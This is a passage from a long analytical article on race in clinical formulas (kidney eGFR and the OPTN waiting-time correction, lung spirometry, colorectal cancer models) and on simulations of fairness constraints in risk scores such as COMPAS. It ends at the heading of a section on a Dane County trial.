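Waiting time largely determines who gets the next suitable kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, dealt with the race term in two steps. First, from 27 July 2022, it barred transplant programmes from using race-adjusted estimates. The ban helped patients who had yet to qualify, but not Black patients already on the list whose waiting time had started late.

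The second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to notify its candidates, search its list for Black patients whom the old formula had delayed, and apply to correct their waiting time. Programmes must still do this for newly listed patients. As evidence, they need an old test result that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. If the man in the example had his blood test in March 2019 and started dialysis two years later, his waiting time would now begin in March 2019.

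Only candidates registered as Black can receive this credit, so the network uses race to undo the effects of a formula that used race. A remedy that ignored race could not have identified the people whose estimates the old term had raised. Using race in this way makes it important that race is recorded accurately. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a proposal to require each programme to document how it confirms a candidate's race and which records it searches. Some commenters worried that programmes might overlook candidates of mixed ethnicity.

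Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation of the 2023 rule in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the transplant rate before a policy begins, then estimates how far the rate jumps at that date and how its trend changes afterwards. HealthDay (2026) gives the main results. Among 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, 21,119 received extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, or about 2.4 years each on average. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began.

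A jump at one date could have another cause, particularly since the data began only in January 2022, about six months before the first rule took effect. Two other findings make the waiting-time credit a more convincing explanation. HCPLive's *Rewriting race based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access* reports that deceased-donor transplants increased among Black candidates while living-donor transplants did not. The credit would be expected to have this effect, because a living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person, regardless of that person's place on the list. In a separate analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied 166,099 adults over the 14 months on either side of the rule. After adjusting for differences such as diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis, they found a significant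 rise in deceased-donor transplants for Black candidates only. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates.

After the initial jump, the rate among Black candidates declined by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings per month. At that pace the gain would take more than four years to disappear. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the nephrologist Pranav Garimella attributes the flattening to the policy being a one-off correction, since programmes have now granted most of the waiting-time credits. That may be part of it, but the rate for other candidates also declined by 0.10 a month. If that were the only cause, the decline should have been steeper among Black candidates.

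The effect on candidates of other races is harder to establish. Their transplant rate rose by 0.6 per 1,000 listings, too little to distinguish from no change. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* quotes a commentary by L. Ebony Boulware, a physician outside the study, who took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed these patients. But if the supply of kidneys were fixed, an extra 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for the 31% of candidates who are Black would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the rest. The overall transplant rate rose during the study, which may have hidden such a loss. Some of the other candidates probably waited longer than they would have without the policy.

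### Who received the credit

Khazanchi told the Inquirer he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. The study's published totals imply about 37%, so the two figures probably come from different ways of counting candidates. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a figure close to Khazanchi's from Jesse Schold, who found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year.

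These are shares of all Black candidates, many of whom the race term may never have delayed. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis. They have no earlier blood test that would have qualified them for waiting time without the race term but not with it, so they have no lost time to recover. Others have such a test, but it is in the files of a clinic or laboratory that the transplant programme never searched. National data do not separate the two groups, so nobody knows what share of the people whom the formula delayed have not received credit for the lost time.

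Obayemi and colleagues looked more closely at one hospital, Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black candidates were potentially eligible. By the time staff reviewed them:

- 109 (39.8%) received extra time, with a median of 1.7 years and an average of 2.7;
- 104 had no qualifying test result that staff could find;
- 26 had already received a transplant;
- 26 had come off the list;
- 9 had died.

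Leaving out the last three groups, 109 of the remaining 213 candidates, about half, received credit. The gains ranged from one month to 21 years, and 27 of the 109 had received a kidney by July 2024. Obayemi and colleagues describe all 274 as eligible, but that count came from a list of Black candidates, not their test results. Some of the 104 who received no credit may have had no lost time to claim. Staff may also have missed some results, because they searched mainly the hospital's own electronic records and patients often have blood tests at emergency departments, dialysis centres and commercial laboratories. The researchers suggest paying people to help patients track down old results. They cite two other hospitals where 26% and 54.3% of candidates received credit. The difference could reflect different patients or different amounts of searching.

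Schold suggests that if the search depends on good records, the policy could favour Black patients who already had better access to care, because people who see doctors more often have more test results. At Northwestern, however, patients who received time did not differ significantly from the others in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation. Neither rule helps patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant, a barrier that Garimella considers the larger remaining problem.

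*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) reported that health systems had also adopted the 2021 equation unevenly outside transplant medicine.

### Is the new kidney formula more accurate?

The waiting-time policy assumes that the old formula was wrong about Black patients. The team that developed the 2021 equations tested this by comparing estimates with directly measured GFR. The table shows the median error in each group. Physician's Weekly and *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute (NIDDK), both cover these results. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys clear, and its level depends less on muscle.

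| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race term | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The old formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, as critics said, but deleting its race term produced a larger error in the opposite direction. The 2021 creatinine equation has errors of nearly the same size in both groups but in opposite directions, so their errors differ by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 under the old formula. The new equation is therefore worse by the standard of calibration within groups. A Black patient with an estimate of 20 probably has slightly better kidneys than a white patient with the same estimate.

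These differences are likely to be smaller at the threshold of 20 than in the table. The table's medians include people with healthy kidneys, and because the formulas multiply their terms, the same percentage error is fewer points when GFR is low. Errors for individuals are much larger than the differences between groups. Under the 2009 equation, 85.1% of Black patients and 89.5% of others had an estimate within 30% of their measured GFR. A patient whose estimate is 20 and within that margin could still have a true GFR anywhere from about 15 to 29.

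Results from other datasets are less consistent. Yan and colleagues combined studies that compared Black and non-Black patients and found that creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 points too low for Black patients. Equations based on cystatin C alone, which need no race term, were on average 0.5 points too high for Black patients and 0.1 too low for others. This is the strongest argument for removing race, because a better measurement mostly avoids the old trade-off. The pooled averages for creatinine are less useful because they mix equations that use race with equations that don't.

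Merchant, Gadegbeku and colleagues (2023), doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, warn in *GFR Equations* that removing race from the formula could bring Black patients earlier treatment but could also have negative effects. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug when GFR is low. Doctors should not give metformin, a common diabetes drug, to patients with an estimate below 30. A 50-year-old Black man with an estimate of 32 under the old formula has one of about 29 under the new one, so he may lose the drug even though his health has not changed. He loses it unnecessarily if his true GFR is above 30, but if it is below 30, the old formula was exposing him to a risk.

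Living donors face a similar problem, since hospitals want donors with healthy kidneys. The 12.3-point error in Yan and colleagues' review came from a California study of potential donors, only 37 of them Black, that used the 2009 equation without its race term. A hospital that relied on that equation alone might turn away a healthy Black donor.

### Removing race from lung tests

Lung tests used race differently. In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air comes out and how fast. The software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently the same race. The expected values were lower for Black people, so the same result looked healthier for a Black patient.

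As an invented example, suppose a white man and a Black man each blow out 3 litres. If the expected value is 4 litres for the white man and 3.5 for the Black man, they score 75% and 86% of their expected values. With a common expected value of 3.8 litres, both score 79%. The Black man's lungs now look worse and the white man's look better, although neither man's lungs have changed. If 80% is the lower limit for normal, the Black man's result changes from normal to below normal.

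In 2022 an international group published race-neutral equations that are in effect a weighted average across racial groups. In a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, James Diao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues estimated the consequences of adopting them. Scientific American's *Removing Race from Tests for Lung Disease Could Benefit Millions* describes the study. Diao and colleagues applied the old and new equations to data from 369,077 people in the US and UK, and used a representative US survey to project the results nationwide.

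The two sets of equations predicted illness about equally well. The researchers tested predictions of breathlessness, hospital stays, new lung disease and death using the C statistic, which is the same as the AUC for outcomes of this kind. Switching equations changed the C statistic by between −0.008 and 0.011. For breathlessness during exertion, it went from 0.634 to 0.632.

The projected changes in classification were much larger. About 12.5 million Americans might gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing, 8.16 million might get a different medical impairment rating, and 2.28 million might become eligible or ineligible for firefighting. The effects on Black and white people were mostly in opposite directions:

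| Effect of the race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of low lung capacity without blocked airways | up 141% | down 69% |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Adults whose results would bar them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | up $1.10 billion | down $0.52 billion |

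These figures are projections, and some overstate the practical effect. Most of the 754,000 Black adults have no plans to become firefighters, and doctors also use scans and physical examinations to diagnose lung disease. The proportional changes are more reliable than the totals.

### Why equal accuracy could not settle the choice

Suppose four Black patients score 92%, 88%, 84% and 78% of normal under the old equations, and the new ones lower each score by 8 points. The order stays the same, so the C statistic, which depends only on ranking, cannot change within the group. But with a limit of 80%, the old equations classify one patient as impaired and the new ones classify two. The real change was not exactly uniform, but this effect is the main reason the C statistics could be so similar even though millions of classifications changed.

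Diao's team did find differences when it compared the equations at the usual cut-off for an abnormal result. For most outcomes, the race-neutral equations flagged more of the Black participants who were ill, but also more of those who were not. Among Hispanic and white participants, they flagged fewer of both. Choosing an equation therefore means choosing which errors each group will bear, as with the false positives and false negatives of COMPAS.

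Which error is worse depends on how the result is used. A Black veteran with a lower lung score may receive more disability pay, but the same score may keep him from getting a job as a firefighter. Scientific American describes a 2023 experiment in which surgeons read hypothetical cases of Black patients with lung cancer. Those who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend the more extensive operation, which has a better chance of curing the cancer but removes more lung. Some patients would miss a cure, while others would avoid an operation that their lungs could not withstand. The rules for jobs and disability pay define eligibility by the lung score itself, so in those cases there is no outcome to predict.

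Better data on the "healthy" people used to set the expected values could settle part of the dispute. The old equations are based on the assumption that healthy Black people naturally have lower lung capacity. If the Black volunteers in the original samples had more often breathed polluted air or worked in dusty jobs, the resulting damage was counted as normal, and the newly flagged Black patients would include many with real disease that doctors had missed. If the difference is harmless, many of these patients were flagged in error. Diao and colleagues say that further research is needed to tell which explanation is right, and their C statistics cannot show this.

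The medical profession has largely chosen the race-neutral equations anyway. The American Thoracic Society recommended them in 2023, but *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (2025), also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, finds significant gaps in their use. The paper also points out that replacing the equation in one laboratory does not fix long-standing problems with how disability programmes assess lung damage from work. According to *Scientific American*, most doctors don't know whether their equipment adjusts for race, because the software does it automatically.

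### Cancer models that work better with race

The race terms in the kidney and lung formulas tended to make Black patients look healthier, but in some other models, leaving race out has that effect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. Doctors can use the predicted risk of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor a patient. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of white patients.

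The researchers built one model without race and another that added race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. They flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, a low threshold that reflects how much worse it is to miss a recurrence than to order an unnecessary test. The table gives the gap between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups:

| Measure | Gap without race | Gap with race |
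|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| Recurrences missed (false negative rate) | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Flagged patients with a recurrence (predictive value) | 7.1 points | 4.9 points |
| False alarms (false positive rate) | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |

Including race narrowed three of the gaps and tripled the fourth, the gap in false alarms. It also improved calibration for Black patients. The model without race had understated their risk when it was high and overstated it when it was low. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. If missed recurrences matter most, as they believe, the larger gap in false alarms may be acceptable. An auditor who cared most about sparing people needless tests would prefer the model without race.

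These results depend on small numbers of patients, so a slightly different sample could have given a noticeably different result. Including race cut the share of recurrences missed from 12.0% to 9.2% among Hispanic patients, from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and from 8.3% to 7.0% among Black patients. Judging by the recurrence rates, that is roughly three or four, five, and one fewer missed patients, respectively, or about ten in all. Among white patients the share rose from 3.1% to 7.9%, or about ten more missed patients, so the total barely changed. More complicated models, including one with a separate formula for each race, predicted less accurately overall, probably because each group had too few patients.

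Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, offer a reason why race can improve a prediction without any biological difference between groups. They studied 77,836 adults in the southern US, most of them recruited at community health centres, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. White participants who reported a family history of the disease, a well-known risk factor, had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not. The odds ratio was 0.98 among Black participants, so their reported family history was almost no help in predicting cancer.

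The more plausible explanation is that Black participants' family histories were less complete, since inheritance is unlikely to work differently in the two groups. Black participants were less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9%, compared with 8.4% of white participants) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2%, compared with 4.4%), even though they had a slightly higher rate of cancer themselves. The lack of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient. A model without race treats it the same way for every patient, and this one understated risk for Black participants and overstated it for white participants.

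When Zink and colleagues added race and allowed the weight of family history to differ by race, the model became better calibrated for both groups. As with the lung equations, the overall AUC changed little, rising from 0.606 to 0.613, but who would be selected changed substantially. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half at highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. If doctors used the model to choose whom to screen, leaving race out would mean screening fewer Black patients who need it.

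On this evidence, race is most useful to a model when it makes up for a missing or poorly recorded fact and doctors record the outcome reliably for everybody. In such cases a better measurement may replace race, as cystatin C does for kidney function and a more careful interview about family history might for cancer. Until doctors have that measurement, removing race can leave patients with the least reliable records worse off. Zink and colleagues warn that the argument for including race fails if the target variable is biased. For example, adding race to the cost score would probably lower Black patients' scores further.

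## Simulations of imposing a fairness rule

A designer can add or remove race as an input to a formula, or keep the formula and change the decisions by requiring some measure to be equal across groups. Most of the evidence on what such a *fairness constraint* would do comes from simulations on past records.

### How researchers replay past decisions

A researcher takes records of people whose outcomes are known and gives each person a score. The researcher then applies one decision rule with the fairness constraint and another without it, and counts the errors each would have produced.

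This method depends on several assumptions. The data can include only people who were free long enough to show how they would behave. The simulated judges follow the threshold exactly, and nobody behaves differently because the rule has changed. The recorded outcome also has to stand in for the one that matters. A fair comparison flags the same number of people under each rule. Otherwise, a constraint can appear to help or harm people only because the new rule is more lenient or more severe for everyone.

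### Separate thresholds for each group

The standard way to impose a constraint on an existing score comes from Hardt and colleagues. It gives each group its own threshold and needs only the scores, groups and outcomes, so an institution can use it on a score whose formula is secret. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each group, try every threshold and record the false positive rate and the share of people with the outcome whom the flag catches. Plotted against each other, these pairs form a curve. Lowering the threshold catches more people but also flags more people needlessly.
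2. To equalise only the share caught, choose a target such as 70% and find the threshold at which each group reaches it.
3. Repeat this for other targets and keep the one with the lowest total cost, given how harmful each kind of error is.
4. To equalise both error rates, find a pair of rates that every group can reach. The curves often don't meet at a useful point, so the designer may need two thresholds for a group. The institution flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random in between.

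Random flags of this kind gave both groups in the earlier two-group table equal error rates but raised total errors from 550 to about 631.

Randomising decisions cannot make a group's predictions more accurate, only less, so the group with the least accurate predictions limits the accuracy possible for every group when error rates must be equal. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores to model a lender who profits when at least 82% of borrowers would repay. Using the same score threshold for every group kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Approving the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group kept 92.8%, equalising both error rates kept 80.2%, and approving the same share of all applicants in each group kept 69.8%.

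They see an advantage in this cost because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the groups it predicts poorly. The incentive is weaker in a court, where defendants and crime victims bear most of the harm from bad predictions.

### The estimates for Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, examined how much fairness constraints would reduce public safety. They assumed that a court wants to prevent violent crime but also counts each detention as a harm. If a detention is 30% as bad as a violent crime, the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk of committing one is at least 30%, whatever their race.

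They proved that when a court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule is still a threshold, but generally a different one for each race. An example shows why a threshold is best when false positive rates must be equal. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20% risk and releases people from the same group with a 50% risk. Eight of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. If the court releases the ten, it can detain 16 people with a 50% risk, eight of whom would not have committed one either, without changing the false positive rate. It then prevents eight violent crimes instead of two.

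For their simulation they used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants. They built a new risk model without race, which predicted violent arrests slightly better than COMPAS did (an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73). Every rule detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data:

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
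|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes defendants who would have been released under a single threshold. The rise covers only violent crime by released defendants, so it is not a forecast of violent crime in the whole county.

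Under the single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants who had no violent arrest, the rates were 32% and 14%. Detaining 30% of each group instead would mean detaining more low-risk white defendants and releasing some higher-risk Black defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers but see an argument for the single threshold because it holds everyone to the same standard. They also mention ways to reduce the harm without separate thresholds, such as detaining fewer people of every race or replacing jail with supervision in the community.

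The paper does not discuss a weakness in its estimates. The researchers kept anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years but dropped people with no such arrest if they had been free for less than two years. This looks like the same imbalance that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's files. It would make violent crime look more common under every rule, so it probably affects the percentage rises less than the totals.

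### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem concerns groups with different base rates. But error rates can differ under one threshold even when base rates are equal, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Consider two new groups of 1,000 people, C and D, with accurate scores and a threshold of 30%:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
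| People with a 40% risk | 500 | 250 |
| People with a 20% risk | 0 | 750 |
| People with a 10% risk | 500 | 0 |
| Would commit a crime if released | 250 | 250 |
| Detained | 500 | 250 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |

The base rate is 25% in both groups, and everyone faces the same standard. Group C has twice the false positive rate only because more of its members are above the threshold. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. How a court treats people at the margin, where the decision could go either way, reveals its standard, but its error rate also depends on people far from the margin. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which Corbett-Davies and others expanded for publication in 2023, develops this into a general objection to judging algorithms by their error rates.

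The example also shows how a constraint makes outcomes worse. To equalise detention rates without detaining more people, the court has to release 125 people in group C with a 40% risk and detain 125 in group D with a 20% risk. Released people then commit 225 crimes instead of 200. The increase of 25 equals the 125 people exchanged multiplied by the 20-percentage-point difference in their risk. Needless detentions also rise, from 450 to 475.

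This argument shows that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a double standard, but they may still be harmful, since innocent people in group C are still twice as likely to go to jail. The argument also treats the spread of risk as fixed, although it depends partly on what the designer knows. Better records might separate the 750 people with a 20% risk in group D into some with a 5% risk and others with a 35% risk.

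Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a designer could discriminate using calibrated scores and a single threshold. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and every defendant with a risk score above 30% is jailed. The designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives all of them 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet only Black defendants go to jail. A single threshold is therefore fair only if the scores use the information about each group equally well.

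### If arrests are a biased measure

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that estimates like these are flawed because they measure how well a model predicts arrests, not crime. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crime, and might even cancel the bias that those arrests introduce.

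The example of groups C and D can be used to calculate how much bias in arrests would cancel the apparent increase in crime. Under the constraint, the court released people from group C with a 40% risk of arrest in place of people from group D with a 20% risk. If police caught offenders from group C twice as often as those from group D, the two sets of people would commit equal amounts of crime, and the exchange would not increase crime. If police caught them one and a half times as often, the increase would be half as large as it appears. If police caught them more than twice as often, the constraint would reduce crime.

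The logic is sound, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledged the same problem. They used arrests for violent crimes because these seem to reflect offending more closely than arrests for minor crimes do. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that racial bias in arrests extends beyond drug offences. But neither team measured how unequal arrests for violent crimes were among Broward County's defendants, so nobody knows how much of the estimated 9% is real.

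Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate bias in the COMPAS scores, finding that they were 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people. They say they accounted for criminal history, but the variables they list do not include prior offences, so some of the difference could reflect longer records. They also trained a standard model to reproduce COMPAS's high and low labels, and it widened the racial gap. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to get a high label from COMPAS and 2.7 times as likely to get one from the model.

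Their simulation of a constraint is less convincing than their argument about arrests. They compared a standard model with one adjusted for equal selection rates, and checked both against new arrests over two years:

| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Other defendants flagged | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Black defendants flagged but not rearrested | 63 | 2 |
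| Other defendants flagged but not rearrested | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants rearrested but not flagged | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 |
| Other defendants rearrested but not flagged | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |

The adjusted model treats the groups alike by flagging almost nobody. A court could get nearly the same result by releasing everyone. That might be good policy, but the comparison does not separate the effects of equality from those of leniency. The version with equal error rates has the same problem to a lesser degree, since flags fell from 431 to 219. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the detention rate at 30% under every rule.

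Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore show that predicting arrests less accurately does not necessarily make the public less safe. They have not established that equal detention rates would keep the public as safe, because that depends on a bias nobody has measured.

### Programmes where equality cost little

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had too few places for everyone who might need help. They adjusted the selection, without adding places, so that each programme reached the same share of people in need in every group. This reduced disparities substantially, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

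This is compatible with the Broward County estimates, because the loss of correct choices depends on how much the people exchanged differ in risk or need. If a programme replaces ten people who each have a 52% chance of needing help with ten who each have a 50% chance, it can expect to make only 0.2 fewer correct choices. Scores often separate people near the threshold this poorly. The study shows that a large loss is not inevitable, but it does not show that the loss would be small in a court where the people exchanged have very different risks.

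Another reply comes from *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Black, Koepke and colleagues, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. It points out that many models are usually about equally accurate on the same problem. Two models can each be right about 70% of people but wrong about different people, so one may burden a group much less than the other. An institution that searches among these models may reduce a disparity without losing accuracy.

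The disparities in the first accurate model a company builds may therefore be avoidable. The Broward County study supports this, since it improved on COMPAS with an ordinary statistical method. But once the designer has found the least unequal of the most accurate models, any further reduction in disparity must lower accuracy. The reduction possible without losing accuracy may be small, or may not be on the criterion an institution cares about.

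### Clinical risk models

In medicine, a fairness constraint can do harm even when screening places are unlimited. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, built diabetes models from a US health survey of about 18,000 people. They assumed that screening is worthwhile only for people with a risk above 1.5%, because a test takes time and money. That threshold selects 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of white patients.

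To screen 85% of each group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have unnecessary tests, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need. Equalising false negative rates has a similar effect. Among patients with diabetes, the single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients make both rates 0.7%. Leaving race out of the model would also harm both groups, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

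The example shows that mechanically equalizing false negative rates can harm Asian patients, but the clinic could avoid this harm by lowering the threshold for white patients and leaving the threshold for Asian patients unchanged. It would then find more white patients with diabetes but also order more needless tests. An auditor worried about minority patients would have little reason to demand equal false negative rates here, since Asian patients already have the lower rate. The people affected are also close to the threshold, so each gains or loses little.

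When resources are limited, equality can involve a trade-off that some people would accept. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe an imaginary city that offers defendants vouchers for rides to court. As in Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, offering rides to equal shares of Black and white defendants would therefore mean fewer court appearances in total, but a city might still prefer it.

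Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2021) tested constraints more widely in *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction*, using several health databases, outcomes and patient characteristics. They penalised models during training for giving groups different predictions. The models became less accurate on many measures within nearly every group. Differences in calibration between groups shrank in some cases and grew in others.

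A later study by Pfohl and colleagues, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2022), looked at what this means for treatment. They predicted heart disease and stroke over ten years, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. *Net benefit* weighs the patients correctly treated against those treated needlessly:

net benefit = share correctly treated − share needlessly treated × t/(1 − t)

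where t is the threshold. A doctor who treats at a 10% risk accepts nine needless treatments for each correct one, so each needless treatment counts for a ninth.

Models trained with fairness constraints generally gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary models with well-chosen thresholds, even where the ordinary models had unequal error rates. This is partly because the constraints can make risk estimates miscalibrated. If a constraint makes a patient with a 12% risk appear to have an 8% risk, a doctor using a 10% threshold will withhold a drug that the patient should have.

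The result assumes that the records measure illness equally well in every group, so it does not apply to targets such as medical cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that replacing cost with a different target directed more help to sicker patients.

### When a constraint helps and when it backfires

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard software version of separate thresholds in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, healthcare, lending, education and other fields. Two evaluations used the same law school data, so the eight drew on seven independent sources. Each evaluation tested two or three kinds of model.

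The size of the original gap roughly predicted the result. Requiring equal selection rates narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than five. The evidence for widening is weak because all four cases came from two lending datasets and the increases were small. In the clearest case, the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points, which many researchers would still consider acceptable.

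Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement errors. Narla measured the difference between the most and least selected groups, and the COMPAS test data had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a decision about one person could determine the result. Among groups with at least 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap for all three COMPAS models, from 20–39 points to 16–20 points. Across all eight evaluations, the success rate rose to 13 of 14.

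The health evaluation used survey data on 15,830 people to predict heavy use of medical care. The constraint cut the gap from 7 points to 1 in one model and from 9 to 1 in another, but increased it from 9 to 25 in a third. The third model had memorised its training data, and the software had chosen the thresholds on the same data. When Narla chose them on separate records, the third model's gap fell to about 4 points. A hospital using this method would need to set its thresholds on patients outside the training data.

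Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points in the health models and by at most 3.5 points in the COMPAS models. These figures overstate the loss caused by requiring equality, because the software also changed how it weighed the two kinds of error. Narla did not test the effect of that change separately.

A smaller gap can also hide harm to the group the constraint is meant to protect. In one set of consumer loans, the original model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. The constraint made the rates almost equal, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, so poor borrowers were far more likely to be refused a loan. In a simulation with artificial data, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that a constraint intended to make flags equally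 reliable made them less reliable for both groups.

An institution can detect this kind of failure by looking at each group's rates before and after the change, as well as the difference between groups. Equal detention rates in Broward County would clearly benefit Black defendants by reducing the share in jail from 40% to 30%. But some of the additional victims of violence would probably be Black, because people often commit violence against others in their own community. The simulation did not estimate who the victims would be.

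### Allowing a small difference

A fairness constraint usually has the largest downside when it requires exact equality. When a court begins to move its thresholds apart, the first people it swaps between detention and release are just above and just below the original threshold, so their risks are almost the same. As the thresholds move further apart, the court swaps more people and the differences in their risks grow, so the added crime rises roughly with the square of the reduction in the gap. If this held in Broward County, closing half of the gap in detention rates would raise violent crime by a little over 2%, compared with 9% for closing all of it.

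The 2025 proposal by Wu and colleagues, which limits the gap in false negative rates to a small tolerance, uses this flexibility. Within that limit, it minimises

the sum over groups of w × (α × FNR + β × FPR)

Here w is the group's share of the population, and α and β are the harms of a missed case and a false alarm. For cancer screening, they suggest α could be more than ten times β, because a missed cancer delays treatment while a false alarm leads to another test. They consider the balance much harder to judge in criminal justice.

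Limiting differences in false negative rates would not necessarily resolve ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones, so a court could bring the two rates within five points by flagging more white defendants, without changing Black defendants' false positive rate. It could instead flag fewer Black defendants, which would lower that rate. If the court gave much more weight to missed crimes than to needless detentions, the method would favour flagging more white defendants.

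Wu and colleagues also discuss how hard it is to extend such limits to combinations of race, sex, education and other characteristics. Hundreds of combinations are possible, and many contain few people. In a group of seven, like the Asian defendants in Narla's test data, a different decision about one person changes the detention rate by 14 percentage points, nearly three times a five-point tolerance.

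## Experiments and field studies with judges and clinicians

The simulations of fairness constraints assume that judges and doctors follow a threshold exactly. In practice they can override a score, so a score that treats two groups alike may still lead to decisions that treat them differently.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a calibrated risk score of 60%, so 40 people in each group would commit no crime if released. A judge detains 90 of the 100 in one group and 70 in the other, choosing at random. On average, 36 people who would have committed no crime go to jail in the first group and 28 in the second. An auditor who checked only the score would miss this difference. Overrides can also make decisions fairer, for instance if a judge knows that a score overstates one group's risk and adjusts for that. To learn which effect occurs, researchers have to compare decisions made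 with a score to decisions made without it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

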